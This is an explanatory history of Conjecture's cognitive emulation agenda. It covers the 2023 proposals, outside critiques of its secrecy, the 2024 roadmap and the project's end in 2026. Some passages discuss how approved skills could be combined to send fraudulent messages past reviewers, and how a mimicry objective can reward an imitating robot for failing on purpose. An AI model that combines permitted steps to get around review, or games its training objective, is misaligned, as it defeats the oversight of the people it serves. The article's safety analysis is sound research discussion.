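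Because of its name, cognitive emulation is easily confused with whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a person's brain as software. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a copy an "em". People who think ems would be safe reason that an accurate copy should behave like the person it came from, but the copy would still be a black box. Conjecture instead wanted a system that people could trust because they understood how it worked. A commenter with a neuroscience background grouped CoEm with "brain-like AGI", which imitates the brain's known circuits in simplified form. This seems to be a misreading, because Conjecture had said it did not care whether its systems worked like the brain internally.

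Ought's approach is much closer to cognitive emulation. Ought recommended supervising how a system reaches an answer, one understandable step at a time, instead of rewarding whatever produces good answers. For example, a system that reviews medical trials might find the relevant papers, extract the results and then judge the quality of each trial, and people could check each stage. Leahy's causal trace would serve much the same purpose, and a commenter asked Conjecture what the difference was. The clearest difference is that Conjecture considered it essential to stop the whole system from becoming superhuman, which supervising the steps does not do by itself.

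In Eric Drexler's open agency model, separate AI systems propose plans, criticise them and carry them out, while people decide which plans to pursue. A commenter found this very close to CoEm, because both spread intelligence across several components. But Drexler's components may be opaque, and some may be superhuman at their tasks. His model's safety comes mainly from dividing the roles and keeping people in charge of the decisions. Conjecture wanted the components to be as understandable as possible and to reason as people do.

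CoEm also differs from simply training an AI to do what people do, which has a problem that Paul Christiano described in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and knocking them over the other 5%. A robot can also stack the blocks, but needs ten seconds, and it can knock them over just as the person does. Stacking them slowly never matches what the person does, while knocking them over matches 5% of the time, so a robot judged by how often it matches the person does best by failing on every attempt.

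Conjecture could reply that it wanted to copy the reasons for an action, so a slow robot with the right plan would count as a success. This avoids Christiano's example only if somebody decides which features of human thinking matter. Conjecture wanted to keep human reasoning and drop emotions, and it left speed undecided. Any component that learns from examples of human work will also have the same problem on a smaller scale, wherever it can't do a step exactly as a person would.

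### Where the public description stopped

The July 2023 introduction has the most concrete outline of a CoEm. Conjecture planned to build libraries of "macros", each automating one human-level task using small models trained for it. When a new task came up, a larger system with a person in the loop would build a module for it. Over time the library would take on more complex work. Conjecture ruled out autonomous agents and swarms, as well as ever larger general models. It accepted using gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to learn about the world, but not to train a system's whole behaviour from input to output, because nobody would then understand where the system's goals came from.

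Conjecture argued that a system like this would replace the risk of misalignment with the risk of misuse. Leahy told Greenberg that users would need to follow something like a 200-page safety manual, and that the developers would need government-level security. He said that if the system leaked, somebody would remove the safety measures and everyone would die.

His plans for using it were broader than the macros suggest. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (13 April 2023), he named doing science and running a company as possible uses. He also wanted to use it to produce huge amounts of economic value and offer people whatever they wanted in return for not building AGI. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, which quotes these passages, questions whether a CoEm could run a company any more safely than a black box. Running a company has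 no natural end and calls for thousands of decisions that no manual could list in advance. If a person had to approve each one, the company would move only about as fast as that person.

Neither the February post nor the July introduction listed the reasoning steps that Conjecture meant to emulate, or explained how to measure the amount of Magic in a system or calculate a bound. An engineer automating a literature review in this style would know to divide it into small tasks, use small models where possible and record every step, but would have no way to tell whether the finished system was bounded.

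## Whether outsiders could judge the agenda

People have to decide whether to fund, join or build on a research agenda before the system is finished. To do so, they need to know the method, the milestones, which results would count as failure, what the work will cost, and why other developers would adopt it. The table shows which of these Conjecture's February 2023 post on CoEm covers.

| What an assessor needs | What the post offers |
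|---|---|
| Method | Five design principles, with most technical details withheld |
| Milestones | None before a working CoEm that can speed up alignment research |
| Conditions of failure | A test for a finished system (swap it for the people in a scheme), but no result that would end the project |
| Cost | An admission that this is a slower path to AGI, without a budget, staff numbers or dates |
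| Route to adoption | A hope of ending the most dangerous period before anyone deploys AGI, but no reason for rivals to wait |

The last two rows conflict. A slower project can finish first only if it has a long head start or something slows the others down, and Conjecture described neither.

The swap test can't replace a failure condition, because nobody can run it until a CoEm exists. Conjecture could have said, for example, that it would abandon the agenda if a system of small modules still relied on a large language model for most of its work after 18 months. It may have had such a rule internally, but outsiders couldn't know.

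One commenter was glad that Conjecture had published the post but disliked it, calling it a list of desirable properties rather than a research agenda because it was missing a "how". Another commenter thought that if anyone knew how to make human-like systems without Magic, not much of the alignment problem would be left. This commenter accepted that Conjecture might have a secret idea, but found that the text by itself "sounds like a wish". Outsiders could not tell from the post alone whether Conjecture had a secret method or no method.

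### What readers asked for

One commenter asked for a concrete research path. They thought the approach sounded fine in principle but expected alignment problems to show up in the specifics. Another reader found the idea compelling in the abstract and wanted to know how much progress Conjecture expected and which papers a study group should read.

A third commenter, who praised Conjecture for opening itself up to feedback, asked whether CoEm could compete with end-to-end systems and, if so, whether users would prefer it. If it couldn't compete, the commenter asked, was the plan to wait for lawmakers to ban everything else? The commenter also asked whether Conjecture thought everyone should take this path or only that somebody should try it.

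Several people doubted there was enough time to develop CoEm. One commenter expected mainstream machine learning to become catastrophically dangerous within about five years and thought CoEm would take 10 to 15 years. On those figures, somebody would have to delay dangerous AI by five to ten years, and the commenter was frustrated that Conjecture had not mentioned this. Another would have liked the project better if it had started seven years earlier. Someone replied that a rival human genome project had started about seven years late with a different technology and finished at about the same time. But that technology was faster, and Conjecture expected its own method to be slower.

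The commenter who gave the five-year forecast also estimated that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, while Conjecture seemed to have a handful of people and a few million dollars. But the commenter, who had a neuroscience background, had mistaken CoEm for an imitation of the brain's circuits, so the estimate was for a project Conjecture had not proposed. Better information about the method would have made that mistake less likely.

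Readers also disagreed about what the field would gain if CoEm failed. One sharply lowered their expectations of Conjecture. They argued that small groups usually contribute components that others can use, such as Conjecture's interpretability work, but that CoEm was disconnected from everyone else's research and would matter only if it succeeded extraordinarily well. Another replied that this was a point in CoEm's favor, since people neglect projects that will probably achieve nothing but might achieve a great deal. A third asked whether Conjecture would give other safety groups papers, code, models or anything else they could build on. Sharing these would give the field something even if CoEm failed.

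Some readers responded warmly. One liked that CoEm looked like a plan and that Conjecture understood why simply telling a future GPT to imitate a nice human would not work, but could not be optimistic without seeing details. Another thought lawmakers could use the idea because it is easy to state the rule that an AI may do only what you could pay an employee to do. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* suggests that any AGI will reshape society and that CoEms might do so more mildly. It also concedes that nobody can say how CoEms would affect society until somebody builds and tests them, so more openness from Conjecture would not have answered every question.

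### Which questions Conjecture answered

The longest list came on 9 March 2023, twelve days after the announcement. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* has ten numbered questions, some in several parts. Besides the questions about prediction and redirection discussed earlier, its three authors asked for:

- the building blocks that CoEm would use, and past work showing how to build powerful systems that people can understand;
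- an example of an experiment that would be part of the agenda;
- the way Conjecture meant to extract alignment insights from existing systems;
- the number of technical researchers at the company and the share of its alignment work going into CoEm;
- whether the plan needed governments to stop other developers from using Magic.

They recognised that some answers might be infohazards and hoped that Conjecture could give the rest. Leahy replied that these were great questions and that the company would publish a follow-up post "in the next couple of weeks". A commenter later asked whether it still planned to, and nobody replied in the thread.

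Conjecture did address some of these subjects over the next four months, but in different places and mostly in conversation.

| Question | What Conjecture said | Where |
|---|---|---|
| How would it reduce Magic? | Build from components, and train language models for specific tasks | July 2023 introduction |
| How would people change a system's goals? | It would have none of its own | Clearer Thinking, June 2023 |
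| What would make other developers hold back? | Conjecture would offer them whatever they wanted in return for not building AGI | Future of Life Institute podcast, April 2023 |
| Who would keep the system secure? | Conjecture, after it had merged with one or more governments | Future of Life Institute podcast, April 2023 |

*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes the answers about other developers and security from more than an hour and a half into the podcast, where they were easy to miss. The answers also suggest that even a successful CoEm could be hard for outsiders to judge. If Conjecture and a government kept it locked away, it would look much like any other secret AI, and the public would have to take its safety on trust. Other developers might hear that the design works and copy it without the same caution.

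A former intern published the clearest public account of the strategy in February 2024, a year after the announcement. Conjecture staff had commented on a draft, but the intern presented it as a personal reading of the company's thinking. According to this account, CoEm did not have to compete with end-to-end systems because the strategy assumed that international rules would control how anyone built advanced AI. Its designers could therefore accept a large loss of performance in exchange for safety. The short-term aim was only to show that bounding a system was possible. Researchers would then gradually shrink the black boxes.

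This supplies a route to adoption and at least a rough first milestone. It also changes what matters to an assessor. If CoEm depends on international enforcement, whether governments will act matters much more than how fast an engineer thinks CoEm can catch up with ordinary AI. Readers had asked about this in the first weeks. The intern had also been confused on arrival, having heard that Conjecture was pursuing CoEm but seeing much more going on than a technical research programme.

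### What secrecy can explain

Conjecture said it withheld technical details because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. One commenter couldn't see why this was a reason to hide a method for *controlling* powerful AI. But a CoEm would itself be powerful and, according to Leahy, easy to make superhuman. If so, instructions for building a safe CoEm would also have covered most of the steps for building a dangerous one.

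That argument applies to the method but not to everything else on the assessor's list. The infohazard policy applied only to information that speeds up progress towards AGI, and disclosing the number of people working on CoEm seems unlikely to do that. Learning that the plan relied on a ban would not have helped a competitor much either.

Milestones are a harder case, because if Conjecture had promised that small models would match GPT-4 at some task by a certain date, rivals might have learned that this was worth trying. But it could have chosen a milestone that measured how well people understood its systems instead of how powerful they were. For example, outside engineers could have studied a module and predicted, before anyone ran the tests, which of 100 cases it would get wrong. Accurate predictions would have supported the agenda's central claim without revealing how to build anything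 larger.

### The June 2023 critique

In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, two anonymous authors posting as Omega criticized the lack of detail about CoEm. They thought the project was incredibly ambitious and would take huge amounts of effort and talent, which made Conjecture's plan for carrying it out especially important. But the company was withholding that plan and had not answered commenters who asked about it. The critics were skeptical that the project was feasible.

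They wanted Conjecture to publish more technical detail unless it had a concrete infohazard in mind. In that case, they suggested showing the details to a small pool of trusted safety researchers, who could evaluate the plan.

Conjecture's own rules allowed it to share secrets with outside reviewers, and the added risk was modest if the company chose them well. If four reviewers each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all four keep it is 96%, but this falls to 81% if each is only 95% reliable.

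The value of such a review to other outsiders would depend on who the reviewers were and whether they could publish an unfavourable verdict. The February post's reviewers were unnamed and may have seen only the post itself, which did not include their opinions.

One defender of Conjecture considered criticism of the missing details unimportant, and would rather have read more about how the company would balance profit and safety. That priority is reasonable for someone worried about Conjecture's incentives, but less reasonable for a funder, who also needs to know whether the work has any chance of succeeding.

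### Conjecture's reply

The critics sent Conjecture a draft and printed the company's reply in full. Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They said it contained inaccuracies, criticized strategies they had already dropped, and described private conversations too vaguely for them to respond. They also complained that it focused on Leahy's faults without saying anything good about him. They said their strategy was open to debate.

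Conjecture's main answer to the charge of secrecy was that in August 2022 it had discussed its plans on a Slack channel with the staff of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by Bankman-Fried, and about 15 of the fund's regrantors, who helped decide where its money went. Conjecture considered this a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organisation had gone through. It believed most of the critique drew on those discussions in breach of confidentiality, and thought it sad that its openness had helped give it a reputation for being closed. It offered to publish the whole exchange if the other participants agreed.

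The critics replied that more than 90% of their post was based on public information and their own views. They removed one reference to an earlier conversation and some figures about growth plans, and encouraged Conjecture to publish its past plans.

The funders' audit took place six months before Conjecture announced CoEm. The critics date the company's change of direction to November 2022, and Conjecture called much of the August information outdated. The audit may have been as thorough as the company said, but it can't have assessed the agenda as it stood in 2023.

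Conjecture also complained that the critique did not engage with its current direction. The critics answered that there was little public information to engage with. Conjecture recommended that they ask about whatever made no sense to them and then write a summary, or rewrite the whole post as questions and answers. This advice was the least convincing part of the reply, because three readers had asked ten questions in March and the follow-up that Leahy had promised within weeks was by then more than two months late.

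A better suggestion was a standard questionnaire for all AI organisations, which Conjecture offered to help create and maintain. It would have made the company's answers easy to compare with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The critics did not take up the suggestion in their printed response. Conjecture could also have answered first, since it already had a list of questions.

Conjecture's leaders repeated a standing offer to debate anyone about their strategy, beliefs and research agenda. They preferred to speak on the record and had sometimes turned down people who wanted to debate privately. On 16 June 2023, four days after the critique came out, Conjecture published the offer separately, arguing that public debate forces people either to stay consistent over time or to adjust their beliefs when the evidence changes.

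The critics declined to debate, saying that neither they nor many others who had given feedback had time for something so involved. A debate could have tested Conjecture's views on how soon AGI would arrive and whether its rivals were reckless. It would have been less useful for judging CoEm, because Leahy would have had to withhold the same technical details he withheld in writing. Engineers can also usually find the weak step in a plan more easily when they have a document and time to study it.

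The rest of the reply was about strategy. Conjecture suspected that its disagreements with safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area were turning into attacks on its reputation. It had criticised their support for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought anyone worried about a race should push for a ban on superintelligence. The critics shared some of these concerns and said the disagreements had played no part in their assessment. They softened their tone but declined to rewrite the post. Two days after publication, they added the specific questions about CoEm that Conjecture had left open.

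### Judging the company instead of the plan

Because the critics could not examine the plan, they relied heavily on Conjecture's earlier work, calling an organisation's track record one of the best predictors of its future impact. A commenter objected that Conjecture was doing hits-based research, which means trying many risky ideas in the hope that a few succeed. Because early results are weak evidence about such a group, the commenter preferred to judge its process, and thought Conjecture had responded well to a disappointing start by moving to short projects and publishing preliminary reports.

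The critics asked how anyone should evaluate an organisation if not by its output. They also asked when to expect results from a company with $10 million and a team of twenty.

If each of a group's projects has a one in ten chance of success, the group has a 35% chance of no successes in its first ten projects, but only a 4% chance of none in its first thirty. So ten failures are weak evidence that the group is worse than it hoped, while thirty are fairly strong evidence. But CoEm was one large project, and outsiders can't count failures when there is only one attempt, so they need milestones.

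The commenter compared Conjecture with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also had few finished results but, in the commenter's view, a sensible process. The critics answered that ARC's theory team had only three people, and that its founder, Paul Christiano, had produced important work before starting ARC. The commenter replied that only about eight people had worked on Conjecture's public research, so the difference in size was smaller than it looked. The critics also trusted ARC more because it had publicly described its research method, which they thought came closer to a complete methodology than simply working fast. Conjecture's short projects were public too, but they revealed little about how it would pursue CoEm.

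The same gap affected people looking for jobs. The critics advised most of them to work elsewhere. The commenter thought such advice needed extremely strong evidence, and argued that people who believed in CoEm could reasonably join. Another commenter disagreed about the standard, arguing that employers already promote themselves to applicants and will correct any mistakes in the criticism, while people who warn applicants away usually gain nothing by it. The first commenter came to agree that advice against joining should not need more evidence than advice to join.

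The critics later made an exception for a small number of people who were excited by CoEm, could work without much mentoring and could resist any pressure to do capabilities research. But unless Conjecture told applicants more in private, these people could judge CoEm only from the same short post and interviews as everyone else.

### The critics' own evidence

The critics also asked readers to take some things on trust. Their claims about how Conjecture had presented itself to investors and government officials rested on confidential sources. One commenter pointed out that readers could not judge the claim about officials because the writers, their sources and the officials were all anonymous. Current and former staff had told the commenter who had defended Conjecture's process a different story about the investors, but that commenter could not share all the details either.

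The critics said they stayed anonymous to avoid retaliation and that they trusted their sources. They encouraged readers to ask others in the field and draw their own conclusions. Readers with good contacts could do this, but the critics had written the series partly for newcomers, who do not hear what established researchers say about organisations in private.

Their criticism of CoEm relied on public pages, so it did not have this weakness. Anyone could look for a research path in the February post and see the unanswered questions below it. Readers could check this part of the case even if they thought the critics were unfair to Leahy or wrong about the investors.

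Conjecture's February post remained a common reference for CoEm. Two surveys of the field, the "shallow reviews" of November 2023 and December 2024, link to it, as does a March 2025 essay on bounded AI. That essay appeared two years after Conjecture wrote that it would not share many technical details "for now".

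## What became of cognitive emulation, 2023 to 2026

When Conjecture announced cognitive emulation (CoEm) in February 2023, it withheld most of the technical details "for now". It published a much fuller plan 21 months later, a five-phase roadmap that ended with CoEm. By then, all three people who wrote its sparse autoencoder report had left, and Leahy was campaigning for governments to halt the race to AGI.

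### People, money and politics

Lee Sharkey had left Conjecture by the time he supervised the 2023 follow-up paper on sparse autoencoders. Beren Millidge, the head of research, had also left by the time the essay against strict infohazard norms appeared that year. Dan Braun, the third author of the original report, had left by 2024 and was publishing interpretability research with Sharkey at Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation. Adam Shimi, who had run the Refine incubator, was pursuing other projects by June 2023, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*.

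These departures mattered for CoEm because removing Magic from a system seemed likely to take a lot of interpretability research. But Leahy was losing faith in that research anyway. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, a few weeks after announcing CoEm, he discussed the barriers to interpretability making AGI safer and argued that interpretability would probably be net dangerous by default. The critics date the company's change of direction to November 2022, so the change may have been a cause of the departures rather than a result.

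Conjecture had raised about $10 million in 2022, which was little for a company that wanted to train its own language models. By late 2024 it considered one of the central experiments on its roadmap too expensive and invited the roadmap's readers to pay for it. Its products had also changed. Verbalize, its transcription tool from early 2023, had no obvious connection to CoEm and does not appear in the roadmap. The product described there is a platform for programmers.

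Leahy's political work grew over the same period. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in November he took part in the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. He also worked with ControlAI to press governments for a pause on AGI development. In 2024 he, Alfour, Shimi and two others published *The Compendium*, a long argument about the AGI race and how to avoid catastrophe. In 2025, according to Torchbearer Community's *Coordination takes a team*, Leahy and Alfour called for a citizens' group to campaign for laws on AI risk, and volunteers founded one.

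The campaign for a pause supported CoEm, even if it was also a distraction from it, because CoEm was a slow method and needed something to hold other developers back. If Leahy had to choose between them, he had a good reason to choose the campaign, since it did not depend on a working CoEm and CoEm probably needed a pause.

### AI as a software problem

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) is the fullest public account of Conjecture's later technical thinking. Leahy and Alfour wanted to build "cognitive software", meaning programs for jobs that a manager could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but that nobody can write ordinary code to do. One such job is sorting complaints by how angry the customer sounds. Language models can do many of these jobs, and the roadmap is about making them do so reliably.

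Leahy and Alfour retold a former Oracle employee's story to show what was wrong with current practice. Oracle's database has millions of lines of code and thousands of settings that affect one another in ways nobody fully understands. After changing a single line, an engineer has to run millions of tests, which takes days, and then adjust settings until the thousands of failures go away.

They thought AI developers were in a worse position. Oracle's engineers can at least test one small piece of the code by itself. A neural network can't be separated into pieces like this, so developers measure the whole model on a set of tasks and hope the scores carry over to others. Retraining a model to fix one failure often causes another, and nobody can predict which.

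The Oracle story also counts against part of their case. People wrote that database by hand in readable code, and it still grew beyond anyone's understanding. So replacing a neural network with readable code is only a start, and somebody has to keep the code simple as it grows. The third phase of the roadmap was about this problem.

Leahy and Alfour also wanted simple systems because such systems make it easier to hold people responsible. Suppose a social network's ranking program contained a line that made posts by an ethnic minority 10% less prominent. A court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers who approved it, and clear everyone else. If a neural network has learned to do the same thing, there is no such line, and the company can blame the algorithm.

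| Phase | What Conjecture planned | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | A platform for running programs that call language models | Open for an alpha test |
| 2. Language | CTAC, a programming language for such programs | Early proof of concept, available on the platform |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | Ways to combine many simple programs and keep them manageable | Some debugging tools in use inside the company |
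| 4. Vertical scaling | A controlled way to teach a model new skills and facts | Speculative internal research |
| 5. CoEm | Programs that reason as people do | "A fair amount of work", with few details |

Conjecture did much of the work on the first two phases at the same time, and started on the last two before finishing the others.

### The platform and the language

The platform, tactics.dev, grew out of Conjecture's frustration with its infrastructure. The company had been researching "cognitive algorithms" for almost two years, and Leahy and Alfour reported that poor infrastructure had slowed the work more than a lack of ideas. Researchers could write a clever program quickly but then spent far longer on databases, logins and servers. Conjecture had this problem when it built a writing assistant and a search engine for its own use.

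On the platform, a programmer wrote a short program called a tactic, and other software could use it over the internet straight away. The shortest example was one line:

`selected_animal = $do("give me a random fluffy mammal")`

The command sends the request to a language model and stores the answer. Conjecture's platform handled the server, the database and the accounts, and let the programmer switch between models from different companies.

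By the 2023 proposal's standard, that line is almost pure Magic, because nobody can tell why the model answered "chinchilla" rather than "alpaca". Tactics.dev did nothing to explain such answers, but it did make calls to a model easy to find, much as Rust does with unsafe code by putting it in marked blocks. A reader of a tactic can see which steps are ordinary code and which depend on a model.

The second phase was the language, CTAC, short for Cognitive TACtics. Leahy and Alfour described it as halfway between a programming language and a language for writing prompts. They took the name and some of the ideas from Ltac, a language for building proofs in the proof checker Coq. In Ltac, the keyword "try" runs a step of a proof and, if the step fails, leaves the proof as it was. In most languages, a programmer would have to save and restore the affected data by hand.

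This is useful for programs that call language models, because the calls often fail and the next attempt should start from a clean state. But it works better for proofs than for many office tasks. If a program reserves a hotel, emails the guests and then fails to book their flights, restoring its variables to their earlier values won't unsend the emails.

Conjecture planned to add commands that no common programming language has. "Reflect" would have the model review a record of its recent steps and comment on them. "Reify" would turn such a record into a new tactic. If a model had handled a refund request in six steps, the program could save those steps and use them for the next request. Deciding which steps were essential is difficult. If the first customer paid in euros, the saved tactic might convert every later refund into euros too.

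The language was also meant to track uncertainty as a program runs. If three steps in a row are each 90% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the result is right about 73% of the time. A program could stop and ask a person when this figure fell too low. That depends on knowing how reliable each step is, which is difficult when a language model carries out the step.

Leahy and Alfour chose not to offer these features as an add-on to an existing language, although programmers would have found an add-on easier to adopt. They wanted to change how programs run at a deeper level than an add-on can reach, and to avoid inheriting decades of accumulated complexity. They admitted that CTAC was still "far, far from feature complete".

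### Combining many small programs

The third phase has the most concrete explanation of how a system could become more capable while staying understandable. It was modeled on Voyager, a system by researchers outside Conjecture that uses GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 controls the game only through short programs it writes, called skills, such as one for building a chest, and it saves the ones that work. Later skills can use earlier ones, so the system learns to do harder things while GPT-4 stays the same.

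Leahy and Alfour called this a "crystalline learning system" because what it learns is stored in separate pieces of code instead of spread through a network's weights. People can read the pieces, edit them or write new ones. They can also check a skill before it runs, watch and pause it while it runs, or study the record afterwards.

They then imagined a version that could use a computer's keyboard and mouse for any purpose. They wrote that it would be quite unsafe by default, since nothing would limit what it learned. But they thought making it bounded would take little more work, because its skills would be legible programs and engineers could measure the complexity of each.

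This seems too optimistic. A reviewer can approve a skill for reading a contact list, another for writing a message and a third for sending one, and the three together can send fraudulent messages to everyone on the list. With 200 approved skills there are about 7.9 million ways to run three different ones in sequence, so nobody can review them all.

Measuring complexity doesn't solve the problem either. Leahy and Alfour wanted to revive measures such as cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no decisions in a program plus one. A careful program for calculating income tax might score 60. A tactic with the single line "work out this person's tax" would score 1, because all the decisions happen inside the model. They did say such measures needed improving, and a useful one would have to count what the model does as well as what the code does.

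Their suggestion of formal proof is more promising. They recommended a textbook by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on proving that programs behave as intended. Suppose a language model selects which invoices to pay, but every payment passes through ordinary code that blocks spending above £5,000 a day. An engineer can prove that the code always enforces this limit, whatever the model selects, without understanding the model. However, the proof covers only one effect of the system and does not show that the model pays the right people. For a system with free use of a keyboard and mouse, engineers would need to think of every effect worth limiting.

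Voyager also showed how quickly a skill library becomes untidy. Leahy and Alfour found that it had written some sensible skills but also others with names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would write one mining skill that lets the user choose the ore, tool and quantity. With eight ores, five tools and ten quantities, that one skill would replace 400 separate ones. Conjecture saw preventing this sprawl as the main problem of the phase and had not yet solved it.

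The company had already built some tools for the purpose, including programs that examine a neural network's attention patterns to find out why a prompt failed. So some interpretability work had continued after the researchers left. Leahy and Alfour wrote that these tools were not ready for wider release, but did not call them infohazards.

### Teaching a model one thing at a time

Separate programs are poorly suited to tasks that must be done quickly, depend on a style that is hard to put into code, or require facts that the model should always have available. For these tasks, Conjecture wanted to change the model itself, but without the usual method of feeding it large amounts of data and checking whether its scores improve.

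It proposed "deliberate teaching", in which a developer would add one piece of knowledge, check whether and how the model had absorbed it, see what else had changed, and undo the addition if necessary. Suppose the maximum safe dose of a medicine falls from 40 to 20 milligrams. After teaching the model the new figure, the developer would ask for it directly, check that the model uses it when planning a week's treatment, and check that the model has not also halved the doses of similar medicines.

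Leahy and Alfour wanted to know what information went into a model, which they called provenance, and what general lessons the model had learned from it, which they called cognitive provenance. For example, a model that learns to program from real code is also trained on the programmers' comments, and may learn some human psychology from them. A developer who wanted only a programming tool would want to detect and prevent this.

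A developer who starts from an existing language model can't do this completely, because nobody knows everything the model has already learned. Leahy and Alfour wrote that reverse engineering it "seems hopeless", although Conjecture began with interpretability as one of its main research directions. Their judgement fits what Leahy had argued at MIT.

Their answer was the "empty language model", which would first learn only patterns and no facts. Developers would then add the facts it needed one by one and observe what it did with them, an experiment Conjecture couldn't afford.

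Even with the money, it might have been difficult to separate patterns from facts. The sentence "the surgeon washed her hands before the operation" illustrates English grammar but also contains information about surgery. Developers could replace the real details with invented ones, but a model also needs to learn that people prepare before doing something risky, which is not clearly a pattern or a fact. Leahy and Alfour called the idea speculative and did not explain how they would distinguish the two.

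In the meantime the company worked on finetuning, the further training of an existing model. It wanted to teach a model a set of facts or instructions and predict how the model would generalise from them. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress and thought they knew "how to get all the way", but gave no results. They did not expect the work to reach a public product soon.

The cost of the empty model was a serious problem for the whole agenda. The small programs of the third phase would run on existing language models, whose contents nobody knows. The empty model was the roadmap's only proposal for a language model whose contents its builders knew. Without such a model, the bounds would have to come from the code around the language model.

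### Cognitive emulation as the final phase

Leahy and Alfour presented the fifth phase as speculation about where everything was leading. Once programmers could write reliable cognitive software, they would write programs that solve problems the way people do. People could then follow and audit these programs, and existing institutions could absorb them. This had also been the aim in 2023.

The new material was about teaching. Mathematicians pass on most of their proof techniques in conversation, but a few have been studied so thoroughly that anyone can look them up. One is the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game, which turns a vague sense that two mathematical structures look alike into a procedure with rules. Two imaginary players compare the structures. If the second player can always match the first player's choices for a given number of rounds, then no logical statement up to a certain complexity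 is true of one structure and false of the other.

Leahy and Alfour say a major milestone for CoEm would be turning intuitions like these into reusable software on a large scale. Experts would do this by teaching the system interactively, which would also help them understand their own subject better.

This was more ambitious than Leahy's position in 2023, when he expected to leave intuition to language models. The two positions are compatible if the milestone covers only intuitions that experts can learn to put into words. Proof techniques are a favourable example, since mathematicians have to write their proofs down. The milestone also didn't specify a number of techniques, so an outsider could not have known whether ten would be enough or a thousand would be needed. According to the roadmap, the rest of what Conjecture had to say about human cognition and how to achieve it would "have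 to wait for another day".

### How the plan had changed since 2023

In its July 2023 introduction, Conjecture wrote as if CoEm were already under construction. It said CoEm was the only AI architecture it knew of that limits a system's abilities and makes it reason in ways people can understand. It also promised a clear overview of a system's capabilities at every point in its development. Seventeen months later, the plan still included many of the same components, but CoEm had moved to the end of it.

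| Subject | July 2023 introduction | December 2024 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Trained for specific, predictable tasks and used sparingly | General models from other companies, with controlled teaching to come later |
| Basic unit | A macro that automates one human-level task | A tactic, which a person or a model can write |
| How the system grows | A larger system with a person in the loop builds new modules | A library of readable programs, with people checking them |
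| Starting point | Real workflows that people already carry out | Tools for programmers |

The most important change is in the first row. In 2023 the company wanted to avoid big black boxes, but its first product under the roadmap made them easier for programmers to call. Leahy and Alfour could reasonably defend this as a practical first step, since programmers were going to use those models anyway and would at least do so in a more orderly way. But it means that nothing in the first two phases reduced the amount of Magic inside the models.

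The roadmap answered some of the questions readers had asked in 2023. It named building blocks, gave an existing system as a model and explained how small programs might combine into a larger one. Anyone could also sign up to try two parts of the plan. However, a programmer who tried tactics.dev would have learned whether it was convenient but very little about whether a CoEm would be bounded.

Leahy and Alfour also gave no budget, staff numbers or deadlines beyond calling the plan a roadmap for "2025 and beyond", and did not say what result would make them abandon it. They stated more clearly that the plan assumed nobody would try to build superintelligence directly, and referred readers to a policy proposal, *A Narrow Path*, for how governments might prevent that. They also accepted that good engineering does not stop people from misusing software or writing harmful software on purpose.

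Conjecture no longer gave the race between AI developers as its reason for withholding details. Leahy and Alfour did not mention infohazards, and they described the empty language model openly even though it was a new idea about how to train AI. A commercial company looking for users, staff and investors has good reasons to explain its work, and these may have outweighed Conjecture's earlier caution.

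The February 2023 announcement, the July 2023 introduction and the December 2024 roadmap included no working CoEm, no code for one and no test results. The nearest thing to a public system was CTAC, which its makers presented as an early step towards CoEm.

### The end of the project

Conjecture still presented CoEm as its main research in its final month. A copy of its home page that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026 describes a research agenda focused on building cognitive emulation, in nearly the same words as the 2023 introduction.

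That month, Leahy announced in a Substack essay, "Conjecture: A Retrospective", that the project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* states that the organisation's goal is to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, so Leahy began working full time on the restriction that the roadmap had assumed.

Secrecy under the infohazard policy had no expiry date, so the project's secrets did not automatically become public when it ended. The finetuning results and network debugging tools mentioned in the roadmap were not necessarily secret under the policy, but someone would still have had to prepare them for release. That is unrewarding work at a company that is winding down, especially once the people who understand the research have left for other jobs.

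## What secrecy protects and costs at a small safety company

Keeping a finding secret protects people only if three things are true. The finding has to speed up AI, the speed-up has to do harm, and nobody else can be about to find the same thing. As a formula:

benefit of withholding = *p* × *h* × *u*

Here *p* is the chance that the idea speeds up AI, *h* is the harm if it does, and *u* is the chance that others would not soon find it anyway.

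The company faces most of the disadvantages of secrecy whether or not the idea works. Outsiders can't point out its mistakes, and it has less to show applicants and investors. Other safety researchers may repeat its work without knowing it. If the company closes, what it learned may be lost.

### A worked example

One example is the researcher who suspected that a third of a language model's attention heads learn nothing useful in the first half of training. The numbers below are hypothetical.

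Suppose 500 people work on alignment, so they lose 500 researcher-days if AGI arrives one day sooner. If the idea works, publishing it brings AGI forward by 20 days, which makes *h* 10,000 researcher-days. The idea has a 5% chance of working in the largest models, and there is a 20% chance that nobody else would find it within two years. The benefit of withholding it is then 0.05 × 10,000 × 0.2, or 100 researcher-days.

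| Cost of withholding | Assumption | Expected researcher-days |
|---|---|---|
| Lost criticism | 20% chance that an outsider would have caught a mistake that costs the team 200 days | 40 |
| Recruiting and fundraising | One research post stays empty for 40 more working days | 40 |
| Duplicated work | 25% chance that another safety group spends 120 days on the same idea | 30 |
| Knowledge lost at closure | 30% chance that the company closes first and others need 100 days to redo the useful part | 30 |

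Secrecy would take up 140 researcher-days in total, so the company should publish. It should withhold the idea only if *p* is above 7%, because 0.07 × 10,000 × 0.2 = 140.

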